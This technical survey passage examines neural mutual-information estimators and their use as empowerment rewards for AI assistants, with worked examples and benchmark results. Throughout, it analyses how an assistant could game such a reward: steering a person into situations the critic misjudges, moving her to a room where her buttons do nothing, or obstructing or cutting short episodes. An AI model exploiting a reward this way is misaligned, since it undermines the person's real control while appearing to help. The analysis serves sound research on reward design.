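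Large values cause no special difficulty in measuring cross-entropy, because it is an ordinary average. If the model never gives a fifty-character text a probability below e⁻⁵⁰⁰, ten thousand texts are enough to measure its cross-entropy to within about 8 nats, with 99% confidence.

Both terms are overestimates, so their difference can be too high or too low. Suppose the typist always enters the same fifty characters. She conveys no information, so the true value is 0. An untrained first model that assigns every key the same probability has a cross-entropy of 170 nats. If the second model has learned to copy the text from the screen, its cross-entropy is 0, and the estimate is 170 nats. A better first model would correct this, but we cannot prove from any record that we have found the best model, since text that looks random may follow a rule nobody has noticed. McAllester and Stratos say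 that a lower bound on entropy would prove that no superintelligent predictor exists.

In their test on artificial data with a true value of 106.29 nats and batches of 128, the difference of entropies gave 104.18 nats, while InfoNCE gave 4.85, its ceiling. That comparison is somewhat generous, because they tuned every estimator against the known answer and the models belonged to the same Gaussian family as the data. However, a logistic family that did not match the data did about as well. On text, the method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly shuffled pairs. Mutual information is never negative, so the −2.4 is an error, though a small one.

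An assistant might exploit larger errors of this kind. It could raise the estimate by steering the person into situations unfamiliar to the first model, as long as the second model could still infer her actions from their results.

### Estimators without a ceiling

Other estimators keep the critic and change how they correct for high scores on random pairs. The best known is MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator:

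E[ f(A, S′) ] − log E[ exp f(A, S′) ],

where the first average is over true pairs and the second over random ones. NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the second term with the average of exp(f − 1) over random pairs. The true pair does not appear in the second term of either formula, so nothing stops the estimate at log K.

Song and Ermon proved that this freedom comes at a high price in noise. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n random pairs is at least

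(e^I − 1) / n,

where I is the true mutual information. For MINE, the same expression is the limit on the variance as n becomes large. The noise grows exponentially because the exponential of a random pair's score is usually close to zero and occasionally enormous.

With a thousand equally likely outcomes, for example, one random pair in a thousand matches. The exponential in the NWJ formula is 1,000 for a matching pair and 0 for the rest. The true value is 6.91 nats, but a batch of 256 random pairs usually contains no match and gives an estimate of 7.91. If there is one match, the estimate drops to 4.00. With a million outcomes, nearly every batch gives 14.8 nats, but about one in 3,900 contains a match and gives roughly −3,890. These values average to the correct 13.8, but an assistant could train for a long time before a batch with a match offset the overestimates.

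To keep the noise at the same level, n has to grow in proportion to e^I. InfoNCE requires the same exponential growth in K, so an estimator with noise instead of a ceiling still needs exponentially more samples to measure large values.

McAllester and Stratos reach a similar conclusion about MINE with a different argument. Suppose the critic's scores range from 0 to F, and in a given sample every true pair scores F and every random pair scores 0. The formula then gives F, which can be arbitrarily large. But n random pairs have at least a one in four chance of missing a kind of pair that comes up on average once in n draws. If the missing kind scores F, the true average of the exponentials is at least e^F/n. A reliable lower bound must allow for this possibility, so it can be at most F − ln(e^F/n) = ln n. The paper that introduced MINE had claimed that far fewer samples would suffice, but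 McAllester and Stratos traced that claim to a misapplied inequality in its proof.

Song and Ermon's theorem assumes a perfect critic. Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021), in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation*, extended the analysis to any critic and found that the variance grows exponentially with the estimated value (the mutual information that the critic's scores imply). An assistant that succeeds in raising the estimate therefore also makes it noisier, whether or not the person has gained any control.

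Poole and colleagues proposed a family of bounds between InfoNCE and an NWJ-type bound that has no ceiling. InfoNCE corrects for high scores with an average over the K candidates, including the true one. The new bounds mix this average with a separately learned quantity, giving the average a weight α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives InfoNCE, and α = 0 gives the NWJ-type bound. In between, the ceiling is log(K/α). For K = 64, reducing α from 1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 4.16 to 8.76 nats but makes the estimate noisier.

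The best α depends on the true amount of information, which is the quantity being measured. Poole and colleagues found that values near 1 gave the most accurate direction for improvement when the true information and the batch were both small, and values near 0 did when both were large. The designer of an assistant does not know the true value in advance, and it changes as the assistant learns. None of the bounds Poole and colleagues studied had both low bias and low noise when the information was large and the batch was small.

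### Whether the ceiling matters for single actions

A single human action usually carries little information, because the mutual information between an action and anything else is at most the logarithm of the number of possible actions. ESR's published encoding example has six actions, so the limit is ln 6 = 1.79 nats. The ceiling for K = 256 is 5.55 nats, which is high enough to measure this. If the six actions have six distinct results, a perfect critic gives an estimate of 1.78 nats.

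The ceiling matters again when the "action" is larger. Four moves in a row, with six options each, can be made in 1,296 ways and carry up to 7.17 nats. A joystick has no fixed number of positions, so only noise limits how much information it can carry. A written message can carry far more than either.

ESR measures one action at a time by taking the difference between two larger quantities, the informed and uninformed scores. Both scores include everything the current state reveals about the future, most of which is unrelated to the person's choice.

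Suppose the record covers a thousand hallways, each with four working buttons leading to its own four rooms. Knowing the hallway narrows the later room down from 4,000 possibilities to four, which provides ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats of information. Knowing the button as well brings the total to ln 4,000 = 8.29 nats. The difference is the 1.39 nats that the person controls, but both totals are above the ceiling for K = 256. Estimating them using InfoNCE with perfect critics would give 5.38 and 5.50 nats, a difference of only 0.12.

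ESR's raw critic scores avoid this error, but saturation of the InfoNCE loss still affects how well the critics learn. In the example, an informed critic that ignores the buttons achieves 5.38 out of a possible 5.50. In 77% of the tests, no other candidate comes from the same hallway, so the critic can pick the right room without knowing which button the person pressed. With a million hallways, learning what the buttons do would improve the result by about 0.0001 nats.

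The formula for the training updates leads to the same conclusion. *Promise and challenges of heart chamber segmentation from non-contrast CT scans* (2026), a medical-imaging paper that discusses the same loss, gives the multiplier that scales each update:

1 − exp f₁ / (exp f₁ + exp f₂ + … + exp f_K).

This multiplier is 1 minus the probability that the critic gives to the true partner. Once that probability reaches 99.9%, the multiplier is a thousandth, and the critic learns almost nothing from the test. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021), whose subtitle mentions the "log-K curse", identifies the same difficulty in improving the critic further after InfoNCE has reached log K.

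The critic may reach that point without learning what the assistant needs. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) argue in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that a powerful network can minimize the loss by exaggerating one small but recognizable difference between true and random pairs. In ESR's gridworld, the layout of the blocks might provide such a difference. A state from a few steps later has nearly the same layout as the current one, while a state from another episode usually does not, so the critic could often identify the true pair without using the person's move. It is unclear how much this affected ESR. Its gains in task reward suggest that the critics learned something about the person's influence, but Myers and colleagues report no experiment that varies the number of candidates.

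Poole and colleagues note that the optimal critic does not depend on K, so small batches can still train it in principle, and a large batch is necessary only for reading off the InfoNCE value itself. With enough data and training, ESR's two scores in the thousand hallways could settle at 6.91 and 8.29, apart from constants, even with K = 2. The obstacle is that useful comparisons are rare in the training data. In a record of a million hallways, only about one in thirty batches of 256 moments would include two from the same hallway.

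Until the critics have learned the difference, even modest errors can obscure it. In the example with a thousand hallways, an informed score that is 10% too high adds 0.83 nats to the reward, more than half of the 1.39 nats that the person really controls.

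## When the estimate can exceed the true value

A learned estimate of empowerment can exceed the true value on average unless it is a valid lower bound on mutual information, computed on fresh samples from the assistant's current policy. If an assistant raises the average of such a bound from 1 nat to 1.2 nats, the person's actions now carry at least 1.2 nats of information about what happens next, although some of it may concern outcomes she doesn't care about. ESR, which rewards the assistant with a difference between raw critic scores, fails to meet several of these conditions.

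### Why a mistaken critic cannot raise InfoNCE

The guarantee holds for every critic, even an untrained or mistaken one. To prove this, Poole and colleagues start from the NWJ bound and set its critic to 1 plus the logarithm of the InfoNCE ratio, which is the exponential of one candidate's score divided by the average of that exponential over all K candidates. The bound then equals 1, plus the average logarithm of the ratio for true pairs, minus the average ratio for random pairs. The random candidates are interchangeable, so the average ratio for random pairs is exactly 1, whatever scores the critic gives. The two 1s cancel and leave InfoNCE.

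For example, suppose each button sends the person to one of four rooms at random, so the true value is 0. The critic wrongly scores the room that matches the button 5 and the others 0, as if the buttons worked. The person ends up in the matching room a quarter of the time, so the raw scores average 1.25. InfoNCE with two candidates gives −0.68 nats, because the estimate gains 0.69 when only the room she reached matches the button but loses 4.31 when only the other candidate does, and the two cases are equally common.

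Poole and colleagues point out that an encoder and a critic trained on such a bound both maximize the same objective. The two networks in a generative adversarial network instead have opposing objectives. An assistant rewarded with a valid bound would gain nothing from the critic's mistakes, because they would only lower its reward.

### Reused samples and old records

The proof assumes that the critic was fixed before the samples were drawn. A critic evaluated on its own training data can give an estimate that is much too high. Suppose the buttons do nothing, and the camera adds random specks to every picture. A large enough network can memorize which speckled picture followed which, and so pick the true partner every time. With 256 candidates, InfoNCE gives 5.55 nats on those pictures, but it would give 0 or less on new ones.

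Smaller errors can occur without memorization. If a person presses four buttons a hundred times and the resulting room is random, some rooms will follow some buttons slightly too often by chance. A critic that fits those hundred presses exactly gives an estimate of about 0.05 nats. The log K ceiling limits such errors for InfoNCE, but McAllester and Stratos showed that MINE has no such limit.

ESR is exposed to this problem because its critics and its assistant learn from the same stored experience. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used a similar arrangement in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* to train simulated robots to imitate an expert. They trained a network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the robots' behaviour from the expert's, and rewarded the robots when it classified their behaviour as the expert's. They warn that a discriminator trained on stored experience can easily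 overfit, and they added a penalty to keep it stable.

A fresh sample also stops being unbiased for the winner once it has been used to choose between assistants. If ten assistants are equally good and each estimate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 nats too high on average. Detecting this error requires a new sample.

Old records cause a different error, because a bound computed on them applies to the behaviour that produced them, which may differ from the assistant's current behaviour. Suppose 90% of the stored records date from when the buttons worked, the current assistant scrambles the buttons at random, and the critics do not receive the assistant's action. The mutual information in the stored records is 1.04 nats, but under the current assistant it is 0.

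Mixing records from different versions of the assistant can create mutual information that is absent under each version alone. Suppose an earlier version always brought the person to the kitchen, so she habitually pressed the kitchen button. The current version always brings her to the garden, and she now presses the garden button. Her action has no influence under either version, so the mutual information is 0. If the stored data contains equal shares of records from both versions, the button predicts the room perfectly and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. ESR's critics receive the assistant's action, but this removes the error only if that action reveals which version produced the record.

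Kostrikov and colleagues faced the same mismatch, since their stored samples came from every policy that had appeared during training. In principle, they could have corrected for it by weighting each sample by how likely the current policy was to produce it. They left out these weights because they are hard to estimate and can be very noisy, and found that the method still worked well. So training on old samples can work without this correction, at least when the task is imitation.

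The normalized bound holds for any critic as long as the samples are current, so an out-of-date critic only makes it looser. Raw scores have no such guarantee. If the assistant leads the person into states the critic was rarely or never trained on, the network still outputs a score, and that score goes directly into the reward.

### Small batches and differences between bounds

Some estimators can exceed the true value even with fresh samples and a fixed critic. MINE subtracts the logarithm of an average over random pairs, and an implementation has to estimate that average from a batch. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, so MINE subtracts too little.

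The four working buttons have a true value of 1.39 nats. Suppose a nearly perfect critic scores matching pairs at 1.39 and all others at −4.6. The formula gives 1.38 nats with exact averages, but with batches of eight random pairs it gives 1.85 on average, mainly because one batch in ten contains no matching pair and produces an estimate of 5.99. With 256 random pairs, the error falls below 0.01 for this small amount of information. An imperfect critic lowers the estimate and a small batch raises it, so Poole and colleagues classify the estimate as neither an upper nor a lower bound.

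ESR doesn't use MINE, but it subtracts one score from another. Replacing its raw scores with two InfoNCE estimates would still not guarantee a lower bound, because the difference is too high whenever the second estimate falls further below its true value than the first does.

In the earlier example of a thousand hallways, suppose none of the buttons work. A perfect informed critic still gives 5.38 nats for K = 256 from the hallway alone. If a half-trained uninformed critic reaches only 4.90 nats, the difference is 0.48 nats, which is more than the 0.45 nats of true control from buttons that work 70% of the time.

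The same applies to the estimator that Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner built for language-model agents in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, which also subtracts one critic's raw scores from another's. This estimator is not a variational lower bound, although the paper calls it one when explaining why some estimates are negative, so its estimates can be too high as well as too low.

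### The conditioning residual

Raw scores have a further weakness that more data and larger networks do not cure. Consider one-directional InfoNCE, which uses only the forward test (picking the later state) and not the reverse one. Let c(s, a) be any function of the state and the action, and add it to every score. The test then depends on

exp( f(s, a, g₁) + c(s, a) ) / Σⱼ exp( f(s, a, gⱼ) + c(s, a) ) = exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ).

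The factor exp c(s, a) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The loss is the same for every choice of c, and training has no reason to prefer one over another. A critic that does as well as possible on the test therefore has the form

f(s, a, g) = log [ P(g | s, a) / P(g) ] + c(s, a),

where c is arbitrary. This c(s, a) is the conditioning residual. Its size depends on how the network started out and on side effects of updates meant for other purposes. ESR's inner-product critics have room for it. If one entry of the vector ψ(g) is about the same for all later states, the corresponding entry of φ raises or lowers every score for that state and action at once.

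Researchers who train goal-reaching agents with contrastive critics know this fact well. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) states it in the same form. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conclude that in practice the action with the highest score need not be the one most likely to reach the goal, and they add a penalty to keep c steady. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *Arrive and Survive* that InfoNCE alone does not make scores comparable across actions.

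Poole and colleagues show that the NWJ bound, by contrast, has a unique optimal critic, because adding a constant to the scores changes the bound. But NWJ estimates are noisy when the mutual information is large.

#### How the symmetrized loss restricts it

Myers and colleagues write the residuals of ESR's two critics as constants, C₁ and C₂. They can do this because their loss also includes the reverse test, where the critic picks among moments. Adding a c that differs between moments would distort that comparison. A critic that is optimal on the reverse test can have a free term d(g) that depends on the later state, but none that depends on the state and action. A critic that is optimal on both tests must therefore have c(s, a) = d(g) for every combination of moment and later state, so both terms must equal the same constant.

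The best critic for the symmetrized loss is the logarithm of the probability ratio plus a single constant. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (Zhang, Wada and colleagues, 2023) established this result, and *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates it.

The result applies to the optimum, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. It also depends on overlap between the futures of different moments. Suppose the record covers two buildings and nobody goes from one to the other. A good critic gives very low scores to pairs that mix the buildings, so it passes both tests easily. Adding 2 to every score within the second building barely changes the loss, because the mixed pairs still contribute almost nothing to either denominator. The symmetrized loss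 therefore fixes one constant per building rather than one for the whole record. If both buildings open onto the same street, states on that street connect them, and the two constants have to agree.

#### Whether more candidates remove it

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner are more cautious than Myers and colleagues in one respect. They allow the residuals to depend on the current observation and the action, although their appendix calls the residuals constants. They say that their estimate is accurate only if the difference between the two residuals is close to zero on average, and that both residuals vanish at the global optimum as K goes to infinity.

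The paper's own training procedure contradicts that last claim. The loss in its algorithm contains only the forward test, so the cancellation shown above applies in full for any number of candidates, including the paper's batch of 256. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* contains a closely related result. It trains a second critic on top of one that lacks part of the input, much as an informed critic extends an uninformed one. For any K, the best second critic equals the desired log ratio plus an arbitrary function of the conditioning variables.

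A large K helps in two other ways, but it doesn't remove the residual from the raw scores that both ESR and the language-model estimator subtract. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) proves that the normalized score, which divides by the average over all candidates, approaches the true log ratio as K grows, because the residual cancels and the average converges. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* points out that a large sample of random later states also makes it possible to measure the residual. The average of exp f over such states is exp c(s, a), since the probability ratio averages 1.

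### An example with two rooms

The assistant decides whether a person spends her time in room A or room B. In room A, four buttons work reliably, and she presses them equally often. In room B, the four buttons do nothing. The informed critic has a residual of 0 in room A and 2 in room B, whichever button she presses, and the uninformed critic has no residual in either.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
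| True mutual information | 1.39 | 0 |
| Residual | 0 | 2 |
| Reward from raw scores | 1.39 | 2 |
| Normalized InfoNCE, K = 256 | 1.38 | 0 |

The values are in nats, and the candidates for the last row come from other moments in the same room. An assistant trained on the raw scores takes her to room B, which raises its reward by 0.61 nats per step but removes all her control. Normalized InfoNCE ranks the rooms correctly. In room B, every candidate gets the same score, including the extra 2, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

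An assistant that searches can find a residual of 2 even if such residuals are not typical. Suppose there are a hundred rooms with dead buttons, and their residuals vary at random around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average over all rooms is about right, so the condition that Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner set for their estimate would hold. But the highest of the hundred residuals is about 2.5 on average, and an assistant rewarded with the raw scores would look for that room. A score used as a reward should therefore be free of large errors, even though errors that average out are acceptable in a measurement.

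ESR's critics also receive the assistant's action as input, so their residuals can vary with that action as well as with where the person is. The assistant could then gain reward by moving in a way that has no effect on the person. Myers and colleagues report no measurement of the residual, so its size in their experiments is unknown.

### When even a constant matters

Myers and colleagues treat a constant residual as harmless, which is correct if every assistant collects the same number of rewards. But if the assistant can influence when an episode ends, a positive constant gives it an incentive to prolong the episode, and a negative constant gives it an incentive to end it.

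Suppose an episode ends when the person reaches her goal. A helpful assistant gives her 0.5 nats of control per step and gets her there in 10 steps. An obstructive one gives her 0.1 nats per step and makes the episode last 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the helpful assistant's total reward is 3.26 and the obstructive one's is 0.99. If the estimate adds a constant to every step, the helpful assistant's total changes by 6.51 times the constant and the obstructive one's by 9.95 times, so the obstructive assistant scores higher once the constant exceeds 0.66 nats. If the constant is below −0.59, an assistant scores highest by ending the episode after one step, even if that step gives the person no control at all. InfoNCE training does not determine the constant's sign or size.

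This problem has occurred in practice in adversarial imitation learning. Kostrikov and colleagues compared two common ways of turning the discriminator's output D, a probability between 0 and 1, into a reward. The first, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and the second, log D, is never positive. When an episode ends, the rewards stop, which amounts to a reward of zero from then on. The first formula therefore rewards the agent for staying alive, and the second penalises it for doing so, however well or badly it imitates the expert.

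They use a three-state example to show how the first can go wrong. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from state 2 to state 1 before finishing, which earns the reward for the first move twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, this detour increases the total discounted reward unless the final move earns at least about 50 times as much as the first. In their example, a fully trained discriminator gives the final move only about 1.6 times as much, so the agent earns more by taking the detour.

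Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a similar result for a perfect discriminator that rewards expert actions and gives no reward for other actions. If the discount factor is above about 0.62, an agent earns more by stopping just short of the goal and alternating between right and wrong actions than by reaching the goal. When they trained agents with positive rewards in small gridworlds, the agents failed to complete the tasks.

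In another run, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the reward was a negative constant with no information about the expert. In the simpler gridworlds, the agents still learned to complete the task, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. When an episode could also end in failure, for instance by touching lava, agents trained with negative rewards learned poor policies. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for reward learning, checks for this bias using a three-state world where all rewards are +1 or all are −1.

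#### Futures that end early

The end of an episode can also distort the estimate itself. Contrastive training pairs each moment with a later state from the same episode, and after a failure there are no later states to draw. Li and colleagues show that standard contrastive reinforcement learning then treats the few states before the failure as if they were the whole future. It leaves out a factor they call survival mass, the probability that a randomly chosen later time still falls before the failure. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a failure after five steps, survival mass is 0.05, so the method overstates the chance of reaching those few states by a factor of about 20.

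Their theorem concerns the value of reaching a goal, but an estimate of empowerment trained on such records has the same gap. Suppose four buttons work, but the building shuts down two steps later whichever one the person presses. With a discount factor of 0.9, only 19% of the discounted future comes before the shutdown. If the shutdown counts as an outcome, her action carries 0.26 nats of information about the future. Critics trained only on the states before the shutdown estimate the full 1.39 nats.

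The error affected behaviour in Li and colleagues' simulated robots. Without a correction, some reached the goal and then promptly fell over or hit an obstacle. With the survival mass restored, the robots spent clearly longer at the goal in nine of the twelve tasks, and at least about as long in the other three.

### The race between policy and critic

Whether retraining corrects an error in the critic depends on the type of error. If the critic overestimates a person's empowerment in a place that rarely appears in its training data, the assistant takes the person there and collects data on what actually happens, and retraining on that data can lower the estimate. Underestimates last longer because the assistant avoids those places and collects no data that would correct them.

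The one-directional InfoNCE loss does not push the conditioning residual towards zero. Even if the assistant keeps the person in room B for a million steps, the loss is the same with a residual of 2 as with 0. The residual may still drift as the network changes.

The symmetrized loss can correct the error if the two rooms share some later states. Suppose both open onto the same lobby, and a reverse test compares two moments, one from each room, that are equally likely to have led to the lobby. With a residual of 2 in room B, the critic gives that room's moment a probability of 88% instead of 50%. This raises the loss, so training reduces the residual. If the rooms' futures never overlap, the test is easy whatever the residual, so training does not correct it.

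The correction also needs moments from room A for comparison, and an assistant that prefers room B gradually stops supplying them. If only one moment in ten thousand comes from room A, about one in forty batches of 256 moments contains any, and the rest compare room B with itself. Old stored experience makes the estimate out of date, but it also helps by keeping room A in the comparisons.

Even errors that retraining can fix may persist if there are enough of them. In the example with a hundred dead rooms, about eight have residuals above 1.39, so the assistant may have to keep visiting all eight until retraining corrects its estimates for them, and only then settle on the room where the buttons work. With a million dead rooms, about 83,000 have residuals that high. The critic doesn't have to learn about each room separately if what it learns in one carries over to similar ones. But a network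 that shares its parameters across rooms can also raise its score for one room while lowering it for another.

The policy must also learn from the corrected estimate. Kostrikov and colleagues recomputed the reward with the latest discriminator every time they drew an old experience from storage. If a system kept the original reward instead, the assistant would go on learning from a value of 2 for room B long after the critic had revised it.

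Their results suggest that a policy and a learned reward can improve together without the policy exploiting the reward's errors. Their method did better than earlier ones on several difficult simulated tasks, although the policy was trained throughout to fool the discriminator. But in imitation learning, every update compares the policy with the same expert demonstrations. An empowerment critic has no comparable examples of correctly measured control, and the assistant it rewards helps determine which experience it learns from next.

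## How accurate the estimators are when nothing optimizes them

Researchers can check an estimator by running it on data whose true mutual information they know. This shows how large the estimator's errors are and in which direction, but not whether an assistant trained to raise the estimate would learn to exploit them, because the test data stay the same whatever the estimate is. An estimator that is accurate on ordinary data may still be badly wrong in the unusual situations an assistant could steer towards.

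### Gaussian data

The usual test data are correlated Gaussian variables, because their mutual information has a simple formula. If X and Y each consist of 20 numbers, and each number in X has correlation ρ with its counterpart in Y and none with the rest, then

I(X; Y) = −10 ln(1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.5 gives 2.88 nats, and 0.8 gives 10.2.

Poole and colleagues raised ρ in steps while the critic was training and checked how closely each estimate followed the true value. In a harder version, they mixed the numbers in Y at random and then cubed them. Both operations are reversible, so they don't change the true value, but they make the relationship harder for a network to find. With batches of 64, InfoNCE levelled off at its ceiling of 4.16 nats and the NWJ-type estimates were noisy. On the harder data, the interpolated bound with α = 0.01 came closest to the true value.

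Critics that encode the two items separately, as ESR's do, gave noisier NWJ-type estimates than critics that took both items as a single input. InfoNCE was less sensitive to this choice. All these tests used unlimited fresh data, so no critic could overfit. Poole and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is important for assistants because any record of a person's behaviour is finite.

Song and Ermon measured the errors on similar data, again with batches of 64. They included their own estimator, SMILE, a less noisy variant of MINE. SMILE clips the exponential of each random pair's score to between e^−τ and e^τ before averaging, so no single pair can dominate the average. The table gives the size of the average error in nats.

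| True value | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.99 | 2.31 | 4.00 | 5.89 |
| InfoNCE, cubed | 0.72 | 1.48 | 2.63 | 4.20 | 5.99 |
| NWJ, Gaussian | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.30 | 2.97 |
| NWJ, cubed | 0.66 | 1.21 | 2.04 | 3.21 | 4.70 |
| SMILE (τ = 1), Gaussian | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| SMILE (τ = 1), cubed | 0.47 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 2.16 |

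On the plain Gaussian data, InfoNCE's average estimate rose only from 4.00 to 4.11 nats when the true mutual information rose from 8 to 10 nats.

SMILE's errors are much smaller, but it gives up the guarantee that the estimate stays below the true value. Suppose a person has a thousand equally likely outcomes and the critic is perfect. The true value is 6.91 nats, but with τ = 1, clipping changes the subtracted term from 0 to −0.99, so SMILE gives 7.90. SMILE may also have overestimated in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026), which applied several estimators to data from protein language models. SMILE's scores were about 20% to 30% higher than those of MINE and a bounded variant of MINE. Nobody knows the true value for those proteins, so the comparison can't settle which estimator was right.

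### Consistency tests

No formula gives the mutual information of real images, so Song and Ermon checked whether the estimates have three properties of true mutual information. It is zero for independent variables. Adding a processed copy of something already present does not raise it (the data-processing test), and adding a second, independent pair of the same kind doubles it (the additivity test).

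One set of tests used pairs of handwritten digits and randomly enlarged, rotated or shifted copies of them. The table gives the ratio of the new estimate to the old one. The correct ratio is 2 for additivity and at most 1 for data processing.

| Test | Change to the digit | InfoNCE | MINE | SMILE (τ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Enlarged | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| Data processing | Rotated | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
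| Data processing | Shifted | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| Additivity | Enlarged | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| Additivity | Rotated | 1.00 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Additivity | Shifted | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.32 |

InfoNCE's perfect score on data processing and its complete failure on additivity probably both occur because its estimate is stuck at its ceiling. Adding redundant information doesn't raise such an estimate, which is correct, but neither does adding new information, which should.

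MINE's failures on data processing are more worrying if the estimate is used as an assistant's reward. The redundant copy added no information, yet the estimate rose by as much as 30%. If the same happened with a computer interface, an assistant could raise its reward by displaying the result of each keystroke twice.

No estimator passed every test. Most of the critic-based estimates were close to zero for independent images, as they should be. An estimator built from generative models, which learn the probabilities of the images themselves, did much better on additivity but failed the independence test.

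### Images and text with a known answer

Passing a consistency test doesn't make an estimate accurate. Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, criticize Song and Ermon's tests on this ground and build tests from real images whose mutual information is known. They choose the digit 0 or 1 by coin flip, then pick two different handwritten examples of it. The images have only the digit in common, so they share 1 bit. Ten such pairs, combined into two large images, share 10 bits. For amounts in between, they make the second digit differ from the first at a chosen rate. A rate of 11% reduces 1 bit to 0.5. The text version replaces the digit images with film reviews that a language model has turned into vectors.

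When the true value was 2 bits, InfoNCE's typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.35 bits on Gaussian data, 0.42 on images and 0.40 on text. At 10 bits, it was between 4.1 and 4.3 on all three, roughly as expected given the 6-bit ceiling for 64 candidates. The 2-bit figures are more relevant to single actions, since a choice among six actions carries at most 2.58 bits. An error of about a fifth of the true value is tolerable in a measurement, but it could reverse the order of two similar situations.

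The accuracy of the other estimators varied widely with the type of data. When Lee and Rhee trained the MINE formula without its usual smoothing, it was off by roughly 3,000 bits on Gaussian data where the true value was 10 bits, by 3.1 bits on images, and by 1.5 bits on text. No estimator was best on all three types of data, and larger critics were no more accurate than small ones.

Lee and Rhee also varied things that leave the true value unchanged. They placed the digits on unrelated photographs and gradually made the photographs stronger. With 2 bits of true information, accuracy fell sharply once the photographs exceeded about 40% of full strength. At full strength, every estimator except MINE gave estimates near zero. An assistant rewarded with such an estimate might move a person from a cluttered room to a bare one because her influence would be easier to detect there. That would be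 misranking if she had less control in the bare room.

In another test, they passed the images through a network that recognizes digits and estimated the information left at each layer. Processing can't create information, so the true value can't rise from one layer to the next. The estimates rose anyway, because the later layers present the digit in a form that critics can use more easily. An estimate can therefore rise when someone changes only how the world is represented.

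Later tests have mostly confirmed these findings. Ryu and colleagues reran Lee and Rhee's benchmark 20 times with batches of 64, and their modified InfoNCE followed the true value most closely on all three types of data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of distributions, with true values from 0 to 10 nats. For pairs of single numbers, InfoNCE's average error was about 1.1 nats with 10,000 samples and about 3 with 100. With 100 samples, the larger networks did slightly worse than the small ones.

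Foresti and colleagues also found that a much older method, which is based on the distances between neighbouring data points and needs less computation, beat the critic-based estimators when the data had few dimensions. Estimators built from generative models worked best with large amounts of information but tended to overestimate when samples were few. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case. But Abdelaleem (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, finds that neural estimators can be reliable when a few underlying quantities account for the whole relationship. This may well be true of the influence of a person who can only push boxes around a grid.

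### Sequences over time

A person's actions and their results form long sequences, while most benchmarks use separate pairs. In *ML-PWS*, Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026) tested estimators on simulated systems in which a changing input drives a noisy output. They knew each system's equations, so they could calculate the true value.

In one system, with 30 time steps per sequence and 1,000 training sequences, InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE all gave estimates that were far too low. The difference-of-entropies estimator, which McAllester and Stratos had found nearly exact on Gaussian data, gave estimates that were too high when the output was a strongly nonlinear function of the input.

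Another system was harder because the input changed only the spread of the output, not its average. The three critic-based estimators detected almost no information. The difference-of-entropies estimate settled above the true value and stayed there as the training set grew.

The overestimate came from the model that predicts the output without seeing the input. The output given the input was Gaussian and easy to learn, but the output alone had too many extreme values for a Gaussian model to fit, even with more data. That model's cross-entropy was therefore too high, which made the estimate too high.

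Reinhardt and colleagues avoid the problem by training only the model of the output given the input. They obtain the other model by averaging over all possible inputs, which makes the result a lower bound. But this requires knowing how likely each input is. When an assistant estimates a person's empowerment, the inputs are her actions, and the assistant doesn't know how likely she is to take each one.

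### Measuring the influence of language-model agents

The most direct evidence about empowerment itself comes from EELMA, a method that Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner introduce in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. EELMA adapts ESR's pair of critics to text. It estimates the empowerment of AI agents, with no human involved, so that researchers can evaluate agents without writing tasks for them.

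An agent plays a game or uses a website, and each step produces a written observation and a written action. EELMA pairs each step with an observation from a random number of steps later in the same run. A pretrained language model turns the texts into vectors, which a small network compresses to 32 numbers. Two descriptions of the same situation should get similar numbers, even if they share few words. The informed and uninformed critics then train on InfoNCE with batches of 256, and the estimate is the average difference between their raw scores.

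All the averages in the paper are below 1 bit, well below the 8-bit ceiling for 256 candidates. As with ESR, saturation can still affect what the critics learn, because the wrong candidates come from other runs and often show a different task or website.

#### The check against counts

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner checked EELMA in two games small enough to count the outcomes of each action. In Gridworld, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid with four boxes. The boxes either shut the agent in, left a route open, or shut it in but could be moved. In the Tower of Hanoi, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks among three rods, which allows 81 configurations. For every state, the researchers counted how often each action led to each later state and calculated the mutual information from those frequencies.

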